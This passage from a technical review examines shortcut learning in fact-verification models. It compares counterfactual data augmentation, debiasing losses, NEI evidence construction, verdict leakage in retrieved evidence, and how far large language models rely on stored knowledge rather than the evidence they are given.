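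FEVER Symmetric favors VitaminC because a third of VitaminC's pairs were made by nearly the same procedure. The gains were still 6.8 and 8.4 points on the adversarial claims, which have a different origin.

### Changing the claim is not enough

Altering a claim is easier than finding or writing new evidence, but models learn different things from the two kinds of training data. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered numbers in the claims of QuanTemp, a dataset of real-world numerical claims, and left the evidence unchanged. For example, they made one claim false by changing an unemployment rate from "3.5%" to "six percent". They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on these claims, on VitaminC, or on both.

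They then tested it on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence differs. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.

| Fine-tuning data | VitaminC pairs correct (%) | QuanTemp accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | – |
| QuanTemp with altered claims | 54.5 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC | 96.6 | 80.9 |
| Both | 97.2 | 98.2 |

Training on altered claims made the model about 30 points worse at responding to changed evidence than it had been without fine-tuning. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. That check was enough for the altered QuanTemp claims, but many VitaminC claims include "more than" or "less than". The datasets therefore differ both in the comparisons they require and in whether the claim or the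 evidence changes, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Generating the pairs automatically

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, changed both sides without annotators. Their method starts from a supported FEVER claim and its evidence:

1. A BART language model, fine-tuned on pairs of true and false claims, rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it. "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days" becomes a claim that filming took "less than 10 days".
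2. The program finds the words that changed, looks for the original words in the evidence and makes the same replacement there. It skips this step if more than three words changed, since long replacements often produce nonsense.
3. It pairs each claim with each piece of evidence. The original claim is now Refuted by the new evidence, and the new claim is Refuted by the old evidence and Supported by the new.

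CrossAug can make three new examples from a supported claim this way, but it makes fewer from most. It added about 141,000 examples in total, or 0.58 for each original one. Xu and colleagues count 100,570 supported claim-evidence pairs in FEVER's single-evidence training data. If CrossAug started from the same pairs, it made an average of 1.4 new examples from each and can have changed the evidence for fewer than half of the pairs.

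The results below are averages over five BERT-base runs. The FEVER Symmetric results are for the older version of the dataset, which has 717 pairs. Fool Me Twice is a set of claims that people wrote to mislead other players in a game.

| Training method | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric (%) | Adversarial (%) | Fool Me Twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrased claims added | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
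| Bigram reweighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 65.3 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |

New evidence for the original claims accounted for 8.3 of the 10.1 points gained on FEVER Symmetric, while new claims for the original evidence added only 2.2. This fits the argument about paired losses. A new claim paired with the old evidence is always Refuted, and if the generator made it false by adding "not", the example strengthens the link between "not" and the Refuted label.

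CrossAug beat product of experts by 3.6 points on FEVER Symmetric, but it copies that test's construction almost exactly. Product of experts was 2.5 points better on Fool Me Twice, and the two were within a point of each other on the adversarial claims.

CrossAug has a clearer advantage when data is scarce. With 1% of FEVER's training examples, it did better on FEVER Symmetric than ordinary training on the full set, whereas product of experts helped little or not at all. Unlike the full set, the small samples had equal numbers of each label, which may explain some of CrossAug's advantage over full training.

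In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) generate whole examples instead of editing existing ones. They train a weak model on 500 FEVER examples and use its confidence in the correct label to sort the training set into five groups, from least to most biased. They then train GPT-2 to generate an example from a label and a group marker, and use it to produce examples for the less biased groups. After five rounds, FEVER's training set had grown from 243,000 examples to 607,000.

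BERT-base's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 70.0% on the 717 pairs of FEVER Symmetric, from 63.8% to 72.6% on the newer 712, and from 87.1% to 89.6% on FEVER itself. The group markers seem essential. On HANS, which tests NLI models on misleading word overlap, the full method scored 71.7%, but without the markers it scored 63.1%, close to the 61.2% from ordinary training.

### Premises edited by a language model

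Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used newer language models to make contrasting pairs for SNLI. The method first looks for cues in the hypotheses with a variant of local mutual information that takes the logarithm of the count:

$$\log n(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)},$$

where $n(w,l)$ is how often phrase $w$ occurs with label $l$. This keeps very common phrases from dominating. The ordinary measure ranks "in the" as the top cue for contradiction, although only 42% of its occurrences have that label. The variant puts "nobody is" first, with a share of 100%.

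For examples containing the top 20 phrases per label, GPT-5 mini then leaves the hypothesis as it is and makes a small edit to the premise that changes the label. For instance, to make the hypothesis "The boys are outside" a contradiction, it edits the premise to say that two boys are jumping on a trampoline inside. The method keeps an edit only if two model judges both accept it, although one judge is GPT-5 mini itself.

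Román Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and fine-tuned it on 14,631 of these pairs. In the mixed version, each epoch also included a new sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples. Consistency is the share of test pairs in which the model labels both premises correctly.

| Training | SNLI (%) | Contrast set (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
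| Then contrasting pairs only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then contrasting pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The ordinary examples recovered 4.3 of the 5.3 points lost on SNLI without reducing consistency. Thorne and Vlachos had found a similar effect on FEVER, where mixing new pairs into the original training data avoided the loss from fine-tuning on the new pairs alone.

The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the 468 test pairs come from the same pipeline as the training pairs. The pipeline also never creates neutral examples, so they make up only a sixth of the contrast set. A model can do better there just by answering "neutral" less often, which would also explain part of the loss on SNLI. A test set with no generated examples, such as SNLI-hard, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

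### Wrong labels in generated data

A generated example gets its label from what the edit was meant to do. If CrossAug changed "actor" to "director" in a claim about Tim Roth and then in the evidence, it would pair the original claim with the edited evidence and label it Refuted. But evidence that calls Roth a director doesn't refute the claim that he is an actor.

Language models make such mistakes too. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a human audit of 100 pieces of altered evidence written with GPT-4o, in which 88% had the intended label. The rate was 90% for simple swaps of names and places and 86% for changes of meaning. If CrossAug's examples were wrong equally often, about 4% of its combined training set would have a wrong generated label.

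Deleting evidence avoids having to write any. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, train a language model on each FEVER claim twice, once with the full set of sentences $S$ and once with the deciding evidence $E^*$ removed. The second version has the label NEI and an empty list of evidence:

$$L=-\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)-\log P(\text{NEI},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*).$$

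They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and measured what share of its accuracy on supported and refuted claims disappeared when they removed the sentences it had cited. After ordinary fine-tuning the share was 11%, so the model nearly always kept its verdict. Paired training raised the share to 99% and lowered accuracy with the evidence present only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.7%. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims the model had not trained on, it lowered accuracy much more, from 84.5% to 74.9%.

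FEVER's annotators did not mark every sentence that settles a claim, so deleting the marked ones produces a wrong label when $S$ contains others. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for these unmarked sentences and removed those that a majority found. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points on FEVER and 5.5 on a set of COVID-19 claims, but lowered it by 2.5 on Climate-FEVER.

Even with perfect labels, deleting evidence weakens only part of the cue. A refuted claim containing "did not" now also appears as NEI, but never as Supported. A model could learn to check whether any relevant evidence is present and, if so, use the claim's wording to choose between Supported and Refuted. Training against that shortcut requires evidence that reverses the verdict for the same claim, as in VitaminC.

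### Subtracting the claim-only prediction

Xu and colleagues' test-time correction, called CLEVER, combines the outputs of a claim-only model and an ordinary verifier, which they train separately:

$$O_u=O_{c,e}-\alpha O_c.$$

$O_{c,e}$ is the verifier's output for the claim and evidence, $O_c$ is the claim-only model's output, and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. The printed equation omits $\alpha$, though the text describes it. The verdict is the label with the highest value in $O_u$.

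In one example, a claim and its evidence list the same US states, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The claim-only model and the verifier both wrongly favor Supported, with scores of 0.98 and 0.89. Subtracting the claim-only model's scores from the verifier's leaves −0.09 for Supported and +0.09 for Refuted, so the verdict becomes Refuted.

With two labels, the rule amounts to a moving threshold. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the verifier and the claim-only model give to Refuted, CLEVER answers Refuted when

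$$p>\tfrac12+\alpha\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is $p>q$, so the verdict depends only on whether the evidence made Refuted more or less likely, however likely it was to begin with. That helps when the cue is wrong but can hurt when it is right. For example, if the claim-only model correctly gives Refuted 0.95 and the verifier gives it 0.93, CLEVER outputs Supported. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ would lower the threshold to 0.725 and avoid this error, but would also correct fewer of the verifier's mistakes.

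Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the 717 pairs of FEVER Symmetric, the adversarial claims, and FEVER-Hard, which contains the 3,317 development examples that cannot be classified correctly from the claim alone. They trained every model without NEI examples, so these scores are higher than those of three-label models and should be compared only with each other.

| Method | FEVER Symmetric (%) | FEVER-Hard (%) | Adversarial (%) |
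|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 72.1 | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Bigram reweighting | 73.4 | 78.4 | 64.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.4 | 80.5 | 67.2 |
| Product of experts, Dirichlet calibration | 78.6 | 82.3 | 67.0 |
| CrossAug | 78.9 | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| CLEVER | 84.7 | 90.2 | 68.3 |

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that CLEVER beats CrossAug and product of experts by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims. This is correct for the first two tests, but a method can score higher on both by going against the cue. On FEVER-Hard, a model that ignored the evidence and always gave the opposite of the claim-only answer would score 100%. About 80% of FEVER-Hard examples are Refuted, while 71% of the training examples are Supported, so predicting Refuted more often also raises the score.

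The 717 pairs have a milder version of the same problem, because they include each original claim only with the opposite of its FEVER label. If the claim-only answer matches the FEVER label for a share $a$ of the original claims, always giving the opposite of the claim-only answer has an accuracy of $(1+a)/3$. With $a=0.8$, that is 60%, compared with 40% for always giving the claim-only answer. On the adversarial claims, which are not selected in this way, CLEVER leads product of experts by only 1.1 points, which could easily be noise.

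The comparison also leaves out FEVER's ordinary development set, where most cues point to the right answer and subtraction could do the most harm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can remove useful information about a claim's meaning when the claim contains no obvious cue.

### Gains and costs compared with filtering

The table shows how much each method changed the score of its own BERT-base baseline. It includes only three-label models tested on the older version of FEVER Symmetric. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second stage of training represents filtering.

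| Method | Change on FEVER (points) | Change on FEVER Symmetric, 717 pairs (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage on forgettable examples | +1.0 | +3.3 | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues |
| Bigram reweighting | −0.6 | +3.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| Product of experts | +0.4 | +6.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| Product of experts, ordinary loss and word similarity | +0.3 | +10.5 | Modarressi and colleagues |
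| CrossAug | −0.8 | +10.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| IBADR | +2.6 | +13.5 | Wang and colleagues |

Generated data gives the largest gain, but the best loss-based method matches CrossAug without adding examples. The two approaches may overlap, since combining IBADR with product of experts added only one more point on FEVER Symmetric.

The table omits VitaminC because its scores come from the newer version of the test. Adding VitaminC to FEVER raised BERT-base's score on those 712 pairs from 73.6% to 90.7%, while IBADR raised it from 63.8% to 72.6%. The baselines are about ten points apart on the same test, so something else in the training must differ, and the gains are not directly comparable.

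Filtering requires much less computation or annotation than these methods. It needs a simple model to score the examples, and it shortens the main model's training. CrossAug adds a generator and 58% more training data, and IBADR trains its generator in five rounds and then the verifier on two and a half times as much data. VitaminC required annotators to examine more than 300,000 sentences, though anyone can now reuse the dataset. CLEVER took about an hour to train on one graphics card, but it has to run two models on every claim it checks.

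Filtering should come before adding contrasting pairs. A claim-only model trained on the original FEVER might assign a "did not" claim a 0.83 probability of being Refuted. If a contrasting pair for that claim had already been added, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete the refuted example and keep the supported one, leaving the claim with a single label again.

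## Shortcuts that remain in the evidence

Even when a claim-only model scores at chance on a dataset, a model that also sees the evidence can predict the labels without checking whether the evidence supports the claim. It can rely on patterns in the evidence alone or on how closely the evidence resembles the claim.

Suppose that every claim in a two-label dataset appears once with each label, as in FEVER Symmetric, and that the evidence repeats the claim's key name or number in a share $u$ of the supported pairs and a share $v$ of the refuted ones. A model that answers Supported whenever it finds the repeated word has an accuracy of

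$$\frac{u+(1-v)}{2}.$$

With $u=0.9$ and $v=0.2$, that is 85%. A filter based on claim-only scores would leave this shortcut in place, because those scores give it no basis for choosing one pair over another.

### Word overlap

Current benchmarks often require only matching a claim to a passage. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label about 30,400 examples from LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine verification datasets, and write out its reasoning. The study kept the 24,100 explanations that ended in the correct label and sorted the reasoning into six types. The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although about half the cases in one dataset needed it.

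These proportions may overstate how easy the benchmarks are, since the discarded fifth of the examples probably included many of the harder ones. Finding a passage that states the claim is also a legitimate way to verify it. A model is using a shortcut when it accepts a claim because the words match those in the passage, even though the meaning doesn't.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for that error in a one-billion-parameter verifier they had trained on the explanations. On LLMAggreFact it was the most common error, affecting 5.3% of all examples. On SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims, the verifier more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting claims because the document did not state every detail. Word matching can also cause wrong rejections. A larger verifier rejected "Water boils at 100C" when the document gave the boiling point as 212F.

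### How the NEI evidence was made

Unlike supported and refuted claims, NEI claims have no evidence that settles them, so the dataset's builders must choose what the model sees instead. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built five versions of SciFact's NEI evidence to test how much this choice matters.

| Version | What the model sees for an NEI claim | Possible shortcut |
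|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty "no evidence" marker | Missing or very short evidence |
| Random irrelevant | Text about an unrelated claim | Different topic |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable places that don't settle the claim | Position or source |
| Near-miss | Text that a keyword search ranks highly but that doesn't settle the claim | Shared words mistaken for support |
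| Cited non-rationale | Text from a document cited for the claim, without the deciding sentences | Relevance mistaken for support |

Each version's test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and only the NEI evidence differs. A claim-only model would therefore score about the same on all five versions. Qiu and colleagues trained a DeBERTa verifier on each version and tested each verifier on all of them, keeping all variants of a claim in the same split.

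A near-miss passage can happen to settle the claim, so two annotators checked the labels of 250 near-miss and cited examples. They found that 10.8% were not really NEI. Of the 223 valid examples, 195 were hard, meaning that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. The final test consists of the 54 hard examples whose claims were in the held-out test split.

In the table, NEI-F1 combines precision and recall for the NEI label, and recall is the share of the 54 hard cases that the verifier labelled NEI.

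| Training evidence for NEI | NEI-F1, same version | NEI-F1, near-miss | NEI-F1, cited | Recall, 54 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| Near-miss | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |

The placeholder-trained verifier scored perfectly on test examples with placeholder evidence, but it labelled 87% of the hard cases Supported and the rest Refuted. It gave the correct label, "not enough information" (NEI), an average probability of 0.013. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, failed in the same way. Across five seeds for each of the three models, no placeholder-trained verifier predicted NEI on the near-miss or cited tests.

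Recall alone can overstate the performance of a verifier that answers NEI too often. Training on hard evidence was not enough to produce a good verifier. The near-miss model averaged an F1 of 0.529 over the three labels on its own test, which implies an average of only about 0.46 for supported and refuted claims.

Another test in the study suggests that the placeholder-trained DeBERTa had learned to associate short evidence with NEI. Qiu and colleagues took 114 insufficient passages from the same documents as the deciding evidence. These passages averaged 24 tokens, compared with 217 for the hard near-miss and cited examples, and DeBERTa labelled 90% of them NEI. SciBERT with the same training labelled none of them NEI, so different models can learn different shortcuts from the same placeholder.

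### Mixing the kinds of NEI evidence

Real datasets may contain several kinds of NEI evidence, so Qiu and colleagues also trained on mixtures. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that can label claims without fine-tuning. Hard NEI-F1 is the average NEI-F1 over the near-miss and cited tests.

| Model | Training evidence for NEI | Hard NEI-F1 | Recall, 54 hard cases |
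|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Placeholder, random and position-biased | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| DeBERTa | Near-miss and cited | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa | All five | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen | No fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | Placeholder | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen | Near-miss and cited | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | All five | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For DeBERTa, the mixture of all five worked best, but the model trained on it still had an NEI-F1 about 0.1 higher on the easy tests than on the hard ones. The mixture's advantage may come partly from having more training examples. The Qwen experiment held the number of examples at 831, and the full mixture did no better than near-miss and cited evidence alone.

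Placeholder training removed an ability Qwen already had. Qwen's high NEI recall without fine-tuning came partly from overusing the label, which it gave on 45.3% of the main tests when the correct share was 34.5%. Training on all five kinds lowered this to 34.3% and raised the F1 for refuted claims from 0.53 to 0.80, so the small loss of recall was probably worthwhile.

Smaller experiments on FEVER and HoVer showed the same pattern. On HoVer, where a claim can depend on several articles, Qiu and colleagues made NEI examples by removing one required fact. A model trained with placeholders labelled none of them NEI, while a model trained on such examples reached an NEI-F1 of 0.835. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and the FEVER experiment used only simple word-based classifiers.

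### Checking only the most prominent condition

A claim can also contain several conditions, and a model may check only one of them. An invented example is the claim that a drug lowered blood pressure, and did so more in women than in men. If a trial reports a fall of 8 points in women and 10 in men, the first condition is true but the comparison is false.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, define the shortcut formally. If a claim has conditions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and $E$ is the evidence, a careful verifier accepts the claim only when

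$$E\models c_i\quad\text{for every }i,$$

where $\models$ means "supports". The shortcut requires only $E\models c^*$, where $c^*$ is the most salient condition, the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly. Benchmark builders usually make false claims by changing a prominent number, name or trend. Both rules reject such claims, so a high score cannot distinguish them.

To tell the rules apart, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to organise the evidence for a true claim into directly stated facts, relationships between those facts, and conclusions. They then changed one relationship or conclusion and left the stated facts intact. After people removed ambiguous and accidentally true claims, about 200 remained for each of three benchmarks, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts.

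All eight proprietary models did worse on these claims than on ordinary false claims in every benchmark, by between 2 and 27 points. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 87.3% to 60.6% and GPT-5.4 from 92.5% to 87.7%. With 200 claims in each group, a single difference of less than about six points could be sampling noise, so some of the smaller drops are uncertain. However, it is unlikely that all 24 comparisons would show a drop by chance. Newer models are now available and may do better.

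The models may have checked the false condition and reasoned badly, so the drop does not prove that they ignored it. Explaining how the relevant facts fit together consistently improved their performance, while giving them the facts separately did not, which suggests a reasoning problem. There is also some evidence for the shortcut. A language-model judge rated how thoroughly three models had checked each condition in the clinical-trial claims. The ratings averaged 91 to 92 out of 100 when the models correctly rejected a claim, and 64 to 71 when they wrongly accepted one.

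Telling Gemini to check every condition made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on similar examples had the same effect. Filtering FEVER is unlikely to help either, because most of its claims state a single fact, so a model trained on them seldom has to check several.

### Verdicts leaked into retrieved text

Datasets of real-world claims often take their labels from fact-checking websites and their evidence from a web search, which may return the fact-check itself. In MultiFC, for example, one search result for a claim about a woman stranded on a desert island calls the story a hoax.

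Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, searched the evidence for 16,244 of MultiFC's misinformation claims. They flagged the 69.7% of claims whose evidence contained the address of a fact-checking site or a phrase that reveals a verdict. Manual checks found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These figures suggest that about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence.

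When the evidence leaks the verdict, a model can predict it without using the claim. On the PolitiFact part of MultiFC, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on the search results alone and got 51.3% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they included the claim. The evidence-only model scored 59.2% on claims with detected leaks and 23.0% on the others.

Removing the leaks by hand has a similarly large effect. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, had annotators delete verdicts and commentary from PolitiFact articles on 2,982 claims, spread almost evenly over five labels. Three language models with seven to nine billion parameters scored 45% to 60% on the full articles and 28% to 34% on the edited ones. Guessing would score 20%. The edited text usually still contained enough information for people, who agreed well on the labels of 200 edited examples (a Fleiss kappa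 of 0.71). However, three of the four sets of labels came from annotators who had edited the articles and may have remembered the verdicts.

Editing by hand took about 20 minutes per article, so larger datasets rely on automatic filters. A source filter drops search results from known fact-checking sites, but other sites repeat the fact-checkers' verdicts. Glockner and colleagues found one such verdict on Pinterest. A date filter keeps only pages published before the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) used both filters, excluding more than 150 fact-checking domains and adding a "before" date to each search.

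Date filters also let through information from after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's "before" filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. Some pages had changed since publication, and others displayed links to newer stories. A fact-checking dataset that uses the same filter has the same weakness. Saved copies of the web from before the claim would be safer.

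A classifier that reads the text could catch some of what lists of sites miss. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained one on 91,632 articles to recognise credible, unreliable and leaked evidence. It reached 94.4% accuracy on long texts when it was also given credibility scores for the websites.

Removing leaked verdicts can make claim cues more important again. Among the 100 unflagged claims that Glockner and colleagues examined, only 15 had evidence that refuted the claim without leaking a verdict. If a training example is labeled Refuted but nothing in its evidence refutes the claim, the model has little besides the claim to learn from. In the numerical dataset with both filters, always choosing the most common label gives 57.0% accuracy. RoBERTa scored 63.2% from the claim alone and only 65.3% with the filtered evidence. Someone cleaning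 such a dataset should therefore check whether the remaining evidence justifies each label, and change the label to NEI or drop the example if it doesn't.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

If a filter makes a claim cue useless, another shortcut may be the next easiest way to lower the training loss. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei measured this effect in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023), using artificial tasks with two inputs. They added a word that predicted the label and a second cue based on overlap between the inputs, then trained BERT with methods that targeted only the word.

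The table shows how often the model's answer matched the label suggested by the overlap cue. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Pronouns needing common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

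Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the overlap cue in all three tasks and in three more with number sequences. Confidence regularization increased it in only three of the six. In the synonym task, reweighting almost eliminated the influence of the targeted word, but accuracy on examples without either cue barely changed (67.6% to 67.1%), so testing only for the targeted word would have made reweighting look successful.

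Ravichander and colleagues also tried outright filtering on the synonym task. As they added wrong labels, the filtered model came to rely on the overlap cue more than models trained with any other method. Debiasing worked better when there was no second cue and the real task was easy to learn. Under those conditions, reweighting raised accuracy at comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%.

None of these experiments used fact-verification data, so how much filtering FEVER by claim-only score increases reliance on evidence shortcuts remains unmeasured. A higher score on FEVER Symmetric would not rule it out, because word overlap can solve many of its pairs. Anyone filtering a training set should therefore audit the evidence before and after:

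1. Train a model on the evidence alone. If it scores well above a constant guess, look for placeholders, leaked verdicts and differences in source.
2. Train a simple classifier on the length of the evidence and its word overlap with the claim. An evidence-only model cannot detect overlap, because it never sees the claim.
3. Test the main model on supported and refuted pairs where overlap points to the wrong label. If filtering lowers its accuracy there, the model has probably switched cues.
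4. Test it on NEI evidence of a kind it did not train on, with labels that people have checked. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting each kind separately, along with how often the model wrongly answers Supported or Refuted.

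## Training-data filters for verifiers built on large language models

Large language models store many more facts in their parameters than BERT does, so a high claim-only score is weaker evidence that the wording of the claims reveals their labels. Filtering the training data does not remove these stored facts from either kind of model.

### What large models score without evidence

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on claims alone, then on the same claims with the correct evidence. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion). All answered from a prompt, without training on the datasets.

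| Dataset, two labels | Constant guess (%) | Claim only, range (%) | Claim and evidence, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | about 59 | 53–64 | 61–65 |
| FEVEROUS | 50 | 61–64 | 76–82 |
| ClimateFEVER | about 72 | 72–83 | 79–85 |

The scores for always guessing the same label on HoVer and ClimateFEVER are estimates based on the published precision and recall. The HoVer estimate fits the figures for four of the models, but those for the largest Llama model imply an even split between labels.

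Using stored knowledge alone, every model tested by Bernardelle and colleagues beats chance on FEVEROUS. On HoVer, two models score below the baseline of always guessing the same label, and on ClimateFEVER the smaller Llama only matches that baseline. The paper's conclusion that every model beats chance is therefore too broad.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a measure that corrects for guessing. It was designed for models that answer questions about images, but it works equally well with evidence withheld:

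$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{claim}}-c}{a_{\text{full}}-c},$$

where $a_{\text{claim}}$ and $a_{\text{full}}$ are the accuracies without and with evidence, and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing. For Qwen3-32B, $\rho$ is about 0.44 on FEVEROUS and 0.77 on ClimateFEVER. The model keeps less than half of its advantage over guessing on FEVEROUS when the evidence is missing, but most of it on ClimateFEVER.

These models can't have learned cues such as "did not" by training on the datasets' labels. The claims may have been in their pretraining data, as Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge, or the models may just be good at picking out claims that sound true.

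Access to evidence doesn't always improve accuracy. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a language model judged claims about US Supreme Court decisions with 60.0% accuracy from memory and 57.4% with web search. The search results could have been poor, so this drop doesn't show that the model ignored them.

### Separating stored facts from wording

One way to remove the effect of a model's prior knowledge is to replace real names with invented ones. If "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" becomes a claim about a fictional player and team, the phrase "did not" is still there, but the model has no relevant fact to recall. Suppose a trained claim-only model scores 80% on the original claims and 65% after the names change, and guessing would score 50%. Wording then accounts for roughly 15 points and knowledge for another 15. The split is approximate because some names in a dataset are themselves cues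 to the label.

Claims about events after a model's training data ends serve a similar purpose. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* includes newly collected news claims and alters their evidence, for example by moving US strikes on Houthi targets from Yemen to Oman. A model that has never read about the strikes could still guess that Yemen is more likely, so using new claims doesn't fully stop a model from drawing on what it already knows. The claims also stop being new to models trained on later data.

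In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods of judging claims without evidence, using three models. They built one of their nine test sets from questions about people and things with known Wikipedia page views, so they could compare popular subjects with obscure ones. Methods that used a model's internal states generally did better than those that used its output probabilities.

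Vazhentsev and colleagues value stored knowledge because it lets a model check a claim quickly, without a search. Relying on it is reasonable for screening claims but wrong for a verifier that must follow its source when the source changes. Their method also trains classifiers on labelled claims, so the classifiers could learn wording cues as well as signs of knowledge.

Private facts provide a cleaner test because no model can know them in advance. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that receive a statement about a patient, the patient's radiology report and a cited reference text. A statement such as "Cardiomegaly is absent" (the heart is not enlarged) can be right for one patient and wrong for another. The researchers built pairs with the same statement and citation but different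 reports. A verifier that ignores the report gets exactly 50% accuracy on these pairs.

A simple word-based model without access to the reports reached an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The word-based model outperformed all five prompted language models and seven publicly available verifiers on this measure, largely because many incorrect examples had an irrelevant citation that it could detect without the report.

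It also passed the usual test of removing or replacing the citation. Verifiers trained without examples that contradicted the report passed this test too. But with each verifier's threshold set to accept 90% of supported test examples, they accepted an average of 83% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Adding contradicted examples to their training lowered this to 24%. A test that changes one source can therefore miss a model's failure to read another, and a filter that removes contradicted examples could do serious harm.

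### Citing a passage but answering from memory

Language models often cite a source for an answer that they took from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured this in question answering:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and find a value, such as a date, that appears in both its answer and the passages.
2. Replace that value throughout the passages and their titles with a false one.
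3. Ask again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory.

The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for Llama. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, although the edited passages no longer contained the value.

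The rate rose with the size of the edit. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it was 4.6% when dates were changed by two to five years, 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. Models apparently fall back on memory more often when the evidence looks implausible, so large edits exaggerate the problem. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

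In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the value in the passage but added that the source looked wrong. Such an answer uses both memory and evidence, and a fact-checker might well prefer it to one that repeats the value without comment.

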